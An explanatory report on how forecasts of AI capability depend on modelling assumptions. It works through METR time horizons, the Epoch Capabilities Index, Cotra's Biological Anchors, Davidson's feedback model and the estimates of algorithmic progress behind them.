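# Selective modelling assumptions in forecasts of AI capability

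## What a capability forecast assumes

A forecast of AI capability is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a stated ability, such as writing software as well as a professional programmer or doing most of the work people are paid to do. The broadest target is called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though forecasters define it differently. Every forecast date depends on choices about which quantities will keep growing, how fast, and which will stay constant. Two forecasters using the same data can make these choices differently and reach dates many years apart.

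*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts quantitative forecasting methods into four groups: expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models built on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. Language models drafted most of this RAND review of the field, and its human authors checked it. Surveys and markets collect judgements, and the reasoning behind any one answer usually stays private. Compute models and trend extrapolations use explicit calculations, so a reader can check which quantities the forecaster assumed would grow.

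A calculation of this kind has four parts:

- a measured quantity that stands for capability;
- a rule for how that quantity grows;
- the inputs that drive the growth, such as computing power, data and research effort;
- a threshold, meaning the level of the quantity at which the forecaster says that the capability has arrived.

All four appear in a forecasting model from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The model projects how much computation developers will have for training, adjusts that amount upwards for better algorithms, and compares the result with the amount required for transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution). Epoch derives this requirement by extrapolating a scaling law, an observed relationship between the computation used to train an AI model and its performance. Epoch counts transformative AI as achieved once the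 adjusted amount exceeds the requirement. It calls its estimates of the inputs to that requirement "illustrative and highly speculative guesses".

Many forecasters leave out the inputs that drive AI progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line to past capability scores and extended it three years, warning that this "naive" forecast doesn't account for what drives the trend. Such a forecast still assumes that whatever mixture of money, chips and ideas produced the past rate of progress will continue to produce it.

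### The measured quantity

Much recent forecasting uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To compute it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures:

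probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each AI. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a probability of 0.8.

A time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post of November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with OpenAI's record of tasks inside the company, and put the benchmark figure at 33 times the internal one. If his comparison is right, a forecaster who reads the benchmark figure as a measure of everyday research work starts about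 five doublings too far ahead.

The other common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, or standard tests (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index). Single benchmarks are poor material for long trends because models soon score close to 100% on them. The index gets round this with a formula that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out:

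expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the values together from the results of models that took overlapping sets of tests, so it can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. Epoch sets the arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not.

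When Epoch launched the index, five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Steady, linear growth on one scale is therefore exponential growth on the other. Ho and colleagues give the conversion for the unscaled version of the index:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

They found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of C a year. A constant gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. Whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" therefore depends on the scale used to measure it.

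Equal steps on the chart need not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose close to steadily elsewhere. On this estimate, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an AI's underlying ability improved at a constant rate, its horizon would grow quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, and then its progress would appear to slow. The essay *General capability* makes a similar criticism of the ECI, that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do for IQ.

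### The inputs and the threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute developers need to reach a given level of performance. Despite the name, it includes gains from better training data. Epoch AI wrote in a newsletter post that it suspects these gains account for most algorithmic progress.

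Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as a year earlier, and better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute has then grown twelvefold, so the new model should perform as if the developer had used the old methods with twelve times the previous year's compute.

Ho and colleagues write the relation between capability and compute as

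C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by some amount Δb over a year, developers can reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, the factor is about 6 a year. Their range ran from 1, which is no progress at all, to 50. Almost all of the formula's leverage sits in k, and they could estimate k from only three families of models.

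The threshold can affect the other parts of a forecast. Moving it can change the estimated rate of progress as well as the distance left to cover. In older work on computer vision, Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, showed that the estimated pace of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold with the performance level chosen as the target.

### Rules for growth

Write x₀ for the value of a quantity today and x(t) for its value after t years. Four rules have simple formulas.

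- **Linear growth** adds the same amount a each year: x(t) = x₀ + a × t.
- **Exponential growth** multiplies by the same factor each year: x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T). T is the doubling time, and it stays constant. On a chart with a logarithmic scale the result is a straight line.
- **Logistic growth** starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K: x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) × e^(−r × t)), where r is the growth rate while x is still far below K. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the textbook case of an epidemic, in which infections multiply until most people have had the disease and few remain to catch it.
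- **A step change** is a single jump by a factor J at some date: x(t) = x₀ before that date and J × x₀ after it. Forecasters usually lay it on top of another rule, for instance to represent the invention of a new training method.

Superexponential growth is growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. In some superexponential formulas, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, and the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date, called a finite-time singularity. No real quantity can follow such a formula all the way to that date, but the formula may still be a fair description of the years well before it.

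### One gap, several dates

If a quantity doubles every year and must grow 1,024-fold before some capability arrives, the capability will take 10 years to arrive, because ten doublings multiply the quantity by 1,024. Changing one assumption at a time shows how each affects this forecast.

If the first doubling takes one year and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … + 0.9^9 = (1 − 0.9^10) / 0.1, or about 6.5 years. The infinite series sums to exactly 10 years, so the accelerating forecast reaches infinity at year 10, when a forecast with a constant one-year doubling time reaches 1,024-fold.

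The level at which growth stops matters a great deal. If growth stops at 500-fold, the capability never arrives. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,048-fold, about four times higher, crosses the threshold after 11 years, one year late.

The requirement can change too. It might rise because the remaining problems turn out to be harder than the forecaster supposed. If it doubles every two years while the quantity doubles every year, the gap shrinks by one doubling every two years, and a gap of ten doublings takes 20 years to close.

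| Assumption | Years to arrival |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year, fixed requirement | 10 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 6.5 |
| Doubling every year, plus one eightfold jump in the early years | 7 |
| Logistic growth with a ceiling at 2,048-fold | 11 |
| Doubling every year, requirement doubles every two years | 20 |
| Linear growth, adding the starting amount each year | 1,023 |
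| Growth stops at 500-fold | never |

Measurement errors affect the forecast much less. METR puts the historical error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and in this example an error of that size in today's level shifts the forecast arrival date by one year.

Early data are also a poor guide to which row applies. After three years the plain exponential stands at 8 times its starting value, the logistic curve with the high ceiling at almost exactly 8, and the accelerating curve at a little over 10. An error of a factor of two swamps those differences. The case with a moving requirement produces no difference at all in the measured quantity, because everything that sets it apart happens to the threshold. (The linear rule is the exception: it stands at 4, and a few more years would rule it out.)

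### When an assumption is selective

This report calls an assumption "selective" when a forecaster treats one quantity as growing and a comparable one as fixed, capped or moving in steps, without giving a reason for the difference. Forecasters have no settled name for this practice. In the example, a forecaster makes a selective assumption if they assume that capability doubles every year and never ask whether the requirement might change. A sceptic also makes one if they cap growth at 500-fold without naming anything that would stop it there.

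Forecasters have to hold some quantities fixed, because a model in which everything varied would have more unknowns than any data could determine, and they would learn nothing from it. Whether a quantity should be fixed depends on the reason for fixing it. Three reasons appear in the literature, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

Sometimes there is evidence that the quantity is stable. Kwa and colleagues used a 50% success rate for their main measure and tested whether the growth rate depended on that choice. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204, a difference within the margin of error. This supports using one growth rate for both, but the evidence is limited. It covers models released from 2019 to early 2025, the data were too sparse for a success rate such as 95%, and agreement between two past rates is no evidence that either will last.

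A second reason is lack of data. Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in huge ones. They say that the saving might well depend on scale, but that they don't have the data to test this. The fixed value is then a placeholder, and a forecaster who knows this can try other values and report how far the forecast date moves. This is called sensitivity analysis.

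Convenience is the weakest of the reasons for an assumption, though it is common and often defensible. Ho and colleagues reduce each model's abilities to a single number, mainly for simplicity, while acknowledging that no single number can capture them. When they tested this simplification, it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of results. Its errors on other benchmarks were informative, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse on a test with images. Without such a check, a convenient assumption can lead to large errors. In a post for Epoch's newsletter, the writer discusses his own earlier paper, which assumed that software progress grew exponentially and depended only on time. This implied that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given moment, which he now calls clearly false, and a critic has argued that the true growth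 rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

Calling an assumption selective criticises the argument for a forecast, but the forecast date may still be right, because an unstated assumption can turn out to be true. Stating a reason doesn't guarantee a sound assumption either, since the reason can be bad. The criticism matters more when the assumption has a larger effect on the date. An unexplained choice that moves arrival by six months is a minor flaw, but in the example above, freezing the requirement moved it by ten years.

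Forecasters model AI progress in four main ways. Some project effective compute forward until it reaches a fixed threshold, such as an estimate of the computation a human brain performs. Others take a measured exponential trend, most often METR's time horizon, and extend it at its past rate. A third group expects faster-than-exponential growth and assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, as Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors do in the 2025 scenario AI 2027. Sceptics expect growth to level off, so they assume an upper limit.

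## Forecasting from compute to a fixed requirement

People already measure chip prices, companies' spending on training and the number of operations in a training run, and forecasters can examine what drives them. If spending on the largest training run doubles every six months, for example, a forecaster can ask how long any company could keep paying for it. Extrapolating past benchmark scores doesn't allow this check. The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, so forecasters can also use a rough estimate of its computation as a target, whereas capability trends have no marked point at which AI becomes transformative.

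Ajeya Cotra built the best-known forecast of this kind, Biological Anchors, in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective, credits her with foreseeing that most progress would come from more compute and that better methods would act as a multiplier on it. But it judges her central date, around 2050, no longer plausible.

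Errors can also enter the framework at many points. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy calls it the most informative forecast he knows of, but considers it less reliable because of its "fairly large number of assumptions".

### The requirement

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative model using the methods of 2020. Her main answer comes from a formula:

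training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when running at human speed. P is its number of parameters, the values learned in training, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. H is the effective horizon, the length of experience that makes up one data point.

To estimate F, she multiplied an estimate of the brain's computation, about 10^15 operations per second, by ten because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less well designed than brains. The factor of ten is a judgement based on loose comparisons. Human-made devices tend to use energy 100 to 1,000 times less efficiently than their evolved counterparts. On the other hand, AlphaStar, a game-playing system that uses about as much computation as a bee's brain, seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee.

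The parameter count, P, is estimated from F, the number of operations the model performs per second. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. Reading speeds, reaction times and the firing rate of synapses suggest that a model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Cotra settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Scaling laws fitted to existing models then suggested that training would require roughly 10^13 data points.

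The horizon, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback after every word, so its horizon may be about a second. A model that handles customer service calls might need a few minutes at most. But if a transformative model needs abilities that natural selection shaped over whole generations, one data point might take years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. Depending on the horizon, her median requirement runs from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, a ten-million-fold range.

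She split this neural-network estimate into short, medium and long horizons and added three other anchors:

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
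| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | Data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains over evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The weights sum to 90%. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that transformative AI already existed or was very close, which she found hard to reconcile with how little commercial use neural networks had in 2020.

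"Fixed" means that the compute requirement for 2020 methods stays the same over time, and only algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed. The requirement is still very uncertain, with a combined distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### What grows, and what stops it

In the model, spending, computation per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency each grow at a steady percentage rate and then level off at a ceiling. Cotra gave her reasons for modelling them this way in the last part of her report, which Hadshar (2023) quotes at length in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

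She expected somebody to pay $1 billion for a single training run by 2025. Spending would have to double every six months to reach that, which she thought consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. She expected growth to slow after that. By 2040, she estimated, a company could put hundreds of billions of dollars into a project to build a transformative model, using cash (Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion) and loans against its market value. The final training run might take $100 billion of this, which would require spending to double about every two years from 2025. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She compared this with earlier megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about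 3.6% over its four peak years.

For hardware, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Prices had fallen more slowly between 2008 and 2018, probably because of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend before that had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to project the slow decade forward for several decades. She also expected a one-off sixfold gain from chips specialised for deep learning. She expected foreseeable improvements to silicon to plateau, but thought optical computing or something unforeseen would probably push prices lower still, and she capped the improvement at about two-million-fold by 2100. She considered the hardware forecasts the most likely of all her figures to be "knowably mistaken", since she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed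 an expert.

The table lists the rates and ceilings for algorithmic efficiency. They differ by anchor because, she argued, there is less room for savings on a task that already needs little computation. Her reason for the rates themselves was weaker, and it led to the forecast's largest known error.

Cotra also left data out of the growth equations, arguing that it would cost little compared with computation. She didn't model longer training runs as a separate source of growth, or include any effect of AI systems on the pace of research.

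Cotra compared the computation a developer could afford each year with the distribution of requirements. This gave a probability of about 46% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, with a median of 2052. She thought the reasons to expect delay and the reasons to expect shortcuts roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. The result changed a lot when the inputs varied within limits she found plausible. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative, best-guess and aggressive settings gave probabilities of 2%, 18% and 45% for 2036.

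Hadshar kept Cotra's requirement but replaced her growth rates with median forecasts from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament of "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years, which moved the median date further, to about 2090. The slower growth in spending had the largest effect. By the time Hadshar published, the superforecasters' estimate of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024 was already too low, though Cotra's estimate of $1 billion for 2025 still looked high.

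### Yudkowsky's objection and the 2022 revision

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the fixed requirement. He argued that evolution and engineers use computation in different ways, so knowing how much a brain uses barely helps a forecaster estimate how much an AI will need, which depends on methods nobody has invented yet. In Scott Alexander's paraphrase in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky adds that people keep trying this kind of estimate, that it never works, and that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another one putting AGI 30 years away.

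In Alexander's account, Cotra's side replies that the same method would also have pointed to around 2050 if applied in earlier years. If so, the date doesn't recede as the years pass, which answers the second complaint. It doesn't answer the first, because a requirement can stay the same for decades and be wrong throughout. The weak point is the step from brains to the methods of 2020. Brain computation is the same in any year, but the efficiency of AI methods changes. Everything known about the state of AI in 2020 therefore has to enter through an adjustment such as the factor of ten in F, and that factor came from comparisons with bees and machines.

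Karnofsky concedes much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. On that reading, the evolution anchor is a rough upper limit, and the interesting result is that a large share of the distribution becomes affordable this century. This is a reasonable use of such a wide distribution, which gives much less support to any particular median.

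Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, brought her own forecast forward from about 2050 to 2040. Some of the changes corrected her hardware prices. She had used an ageing chip as her reference when a newer one did two to three times as much computation per dollar, and had used public rental rates when large companies paid a third to a half as much. Developers had also gone from using about a third of a chip's theoretical speed to about half.

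Those corrections multiply to between 6-fold and 14-fold. Her rates for the years after 2025 imply that affordable computation grows about 1.9x a year. With algorithms improving about 1.3x a year, effective compute grows about 2.4x. At that pace, the corrections account for two or three years of the ten-year revision, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. She also revised one input in the other direction, judging a $1 billion run by 2025 a little less likely after technology shares fell.

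### Davidson's feedback loop

In Cotra's model, AI that could do half of all research would not change the pace of research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, removed that restriction in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. His framework, which he describes as inspired by Biological Anchors, keeps the assumption that enough effective compute produces the capability but changes what makes effective compute grow.

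His *Takeoff speeds report* defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that adapting a workplace to use the AI would be profitable and would take less than a year. The report also measures partial progress, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. For instance, AI can automate 20% of tasks when it can readily perform tasks worth 20% of those earnings and there is enough computing power to run copies in place of all the workers.

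AI that automates some research tasks speeds up work on algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute and lets the next models automate more tasks. People also invest more as AI becomes more valuable. Davidson's best guess was that automating every task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating the first 20%. The median result on Open Philanthropy's page for the report is that effective compute covers this gap in three years, growing by an average of about 22x a year. At the steady 2.4x a year implied by Cotra's rates, the same gap would take more than ten years.

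According to Astral Codex Ten, the new calculation moved the median from 2053 to 2043. If the requirement for full AGI stays fixed, a wider gap between the 20% mark and full AGI makes AGI arrive sooner. This may seem backwards, but it happens because AI reaches the 20% mark at a lower level of compute and so starts helping with research earlier.

Cotra's model does omit the feedback loop in which AI contributes to its own improvement, and Davidson gave a reason for including it. But the omission can't explain why her forecast ran late in its first five years, since Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that this contribution had barely begun to have effects. Davidson's starting rate for algorithmic progress was also too low, so he reached his earlier date by adding a feedback effect to an underestimate.

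### The underestimate of algorithmic progress

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra. Astral Codex Ten reported the comparison, which uses measurements from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Effective compute was growing about 10.7x a year, which comes from multiplying 3.6x growth in real compute (spending, cheaper hardware and longer training runs) by 3.0x from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the rate was about 200%.

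Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which re-created six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019. Hernandez and Brown trained each one until it matched the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an early deep-learning system, and recorded how much computation that took. The best classifier of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. The paper also reported a 13-month halving time for software that solves optimisation problems. Cotra knew of one other survey, from 2013, and relied on a colleague's summary of it, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

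She then lengthened the halving times to between 2 and 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on an image classification benchmark, but nobody could yet test a method on a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

Both steps made the figure too low. A 16-month halving time is an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra's adjustment lowered this to 1.3x, which accounts for about a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The other two-thirds is the gap between the study's 1.7x and Crox's 3.0x.

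The study's low figure probably reflects its target. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy goal by 2019, and researchers had already found many of the available savings. That fits Erdil's finding that the measured pace depends on the target. Cotra's argument that progress should be faster on a narrow task than towards general ability was sensible, but the easy target slowed measured progress, and that effect turned out to be larger. By December 2022 Epoch had published a halving time of 0.75 years, or about 2.5x a year. Even Crox's 3.0x isn't settled, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for 16x to 60x a year when later developers catch up with an existing level of capability.

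Cotra gave her reason for choosing a slow rate, so the assumption wasn't selective in the sense defined earlier. It was a placeholder based on very little data, and every date the model produced depended on it.

A worked example shows how much the rate matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose that transformative AI requires 10^33 with 2020 methods, which falls between Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. The gap is ten orders of magnitude, and the time to close it is

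years = 10 / (log₁₀ of yearly growth in real compute + log₁₀ of yearly improvement in algorithms)

If real compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 1.3x a year, closing a gap of 10 orders of magnitude takes 10 / (0.556 + 0.114), or 14.9 years. If algorithms improve 3.0x a year instead, it takes 10 / (0.556 + 0.477), or 9.7 years. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the forecast arrival from about 2035 to about 2030.

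| Real compute, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x | 1.3x (Cotra's adjusted rate) | 14.9 |
| 3.6x | 1.7x (image classifiers, unadjusted) | 12.8 |
| 3.6x | 3.0x (Crox's comparison) | 9.7 |
| 1.9x (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 1.3x | 26.0 |
| 1.9x | 3.0x | 13.4 |

The last two rows suggest that algorithms may not be the only part of Cotra's forecast to go badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten considers her forecasts of spending and price close to what happened, which is fair for the early years, when she had spending doubling every six months. But her rates for the years after 2025 give growth in real compute of only 1.9x a year. If growth continues at 3.6x, that shortfall will matter almost as much as the one in algorithms.

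Faster growth also makes the forecast date less sensitive to the requirement. At Cotra's later rates, the ten-million-fold range she attached to the effective horizon corresponds to about 18 years of growth. At the rates in Crox's comparison, it corresponds to about 7, so Yudkowsky's objection changes the forecast by fewer years than it did in 2020. This depends on real compute continuing to grow 3.6x a year, which limits on chips, electricity and money may prevent.

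## The case for extending the measured exponential

A forecaster who extends a capability trend has to assume that the mix of inputs behind it will keep producing the same growth, but doesn't need to know how much computation a brain performs or how fast algorithms improve. METR's time horizon suits this method because it covers an unusually wide range, from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours.

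### How METR builds the series

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 automatically scored tasks. The 66 shortest are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and come mostly from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes). The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench.

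METR measured task length by timing skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no usable timing, researchers estimated the length. The times are those of capable newcomers. When METR gave outside contractors issues from one of its own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AIs' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

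Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and the logistic curve described earlier turns the results into a 50% horizon. Similar tasks count for less, with a weight of 1/√n for each task in a family of n, so that one large family can't dominate. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line through the logarithms of the leading models' horizons:

log₂(horizon) = a + (release date) / T

METR's trend line runs from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, to OpenAI's o3 in 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, the statisticians who re-estimated METR's horizons, point out that the calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points to lie on a line.

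### Why a plain exponential

The exponential fits closely with only two parameters (R² is at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit). Kwa and colleagues found that linear growth and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted poorly. They decided against more flexible curves because they had only 12 leading models, and a curve with extra parameters would probably have fitted the noise. A double exponential, for example, includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it can always match the data at least as well, whether or not growth is accelerating. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR warns on its page of new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that small differences in the data would then produce very different ceilings.

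These are good reasons for not estimating an acceleration or a ceiling from 12 points. Either could still exist, so the constant doubling time is a placeholder, and Kwa and colleagues treat it as one. Their forecast intervals leave out future changes in the trend, which they consider a major source of uncertainty. They list several possible changes. Training models to carry out long sequences of actions might keep speeding up growth, or it might have produced only a one-time gain. Limits on compute could slow growth, and AI that does AI research could speed it up.

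The case for extending the exponential rests largely on how well the trend has held up when checked. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. AIs did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half.

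As in the earlier worked example, errors in the trend's level affect the forecast less than errors in its slope. If METR happened to choose easy tasks of a given length, it would overestimate every model's horizon, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope much. Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. Halving o1's horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

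The trend can be checked against models released in the year after publication. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At the paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, the best model of early February 2026 should have reached about 3.2 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Forecasters who expected growth to stop that year were wrong, but the plain exponential also underestimated the horizon by nearly two doublings.

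### Where the line starts

In January, METR (2026) replaced its task set with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and published doubling times for three periods. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as their milestone, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. Reaching that milestone from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would take log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings.

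| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Years from 12 to 167 hours | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 2.0 | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 1.4 | mid-2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 0.9 | around January 2027 |

The gap between the first and last rows grows as the target gets further away. A 2,000-hour working year is 7.4 doublings away, which would take 4.0 years at the slowest rate and 1.8 years at the fastest.

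The long window has more models and spans several changes in how developers build AI, so its average already includes some spurts and lulls. A forecaster might prefer the short window if something permanently changed the trend in 2024. The cause may be the reinforcement learning that developers began using to train models for long tasks. Data from older models would then reflect a process that no longer operates. But the short window has few models. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and none for the doubling time since 2024. Choosing the starting year after seeing where the line bends is also risky, because a run of good results will look like a new trend.

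The choice of tasks also affects the recent growth rates. Under the old task set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR carried over the old values for models from before 2023 without re-testing them.

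If the doubling time had been constant, the estimates from the three windows should differ only by noise. Anyone who extends the 89-day rate accepts that the rate has changed once and assumes that it won't change again. Without a reason to expect the new rate to last, that assumption is selective. The 196-day rate avoids this problem but fits recent data poorly. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa still called the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months one of the paper's most important numbers, but he also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every three and a half months.

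### Measurements near the end of the scale

METR (2026) examined its own modelling assumptions in March, mostly using Opus 4.6. That model's time horizon was so close to the length of the longest tasks in the set that the estimate depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. The largest uncertainty came from which tasks happened to be in the set, and was often a factor of two in each direction. Most other reasonable changes lowered the estimate.

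One distortion comes from very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them, so a few careless failures make the fitted slope shallower. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so a shallower slope shortens it for a given h. It also lengthens the 50% horizon of strong models, because there are no very long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve.

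Task lengths are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates. To correct for this, METR added noise to the data, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain.

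| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks, with the noise correction | 5.3 hours |

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from excluding the public RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the result shows how much a few tasks can matter.

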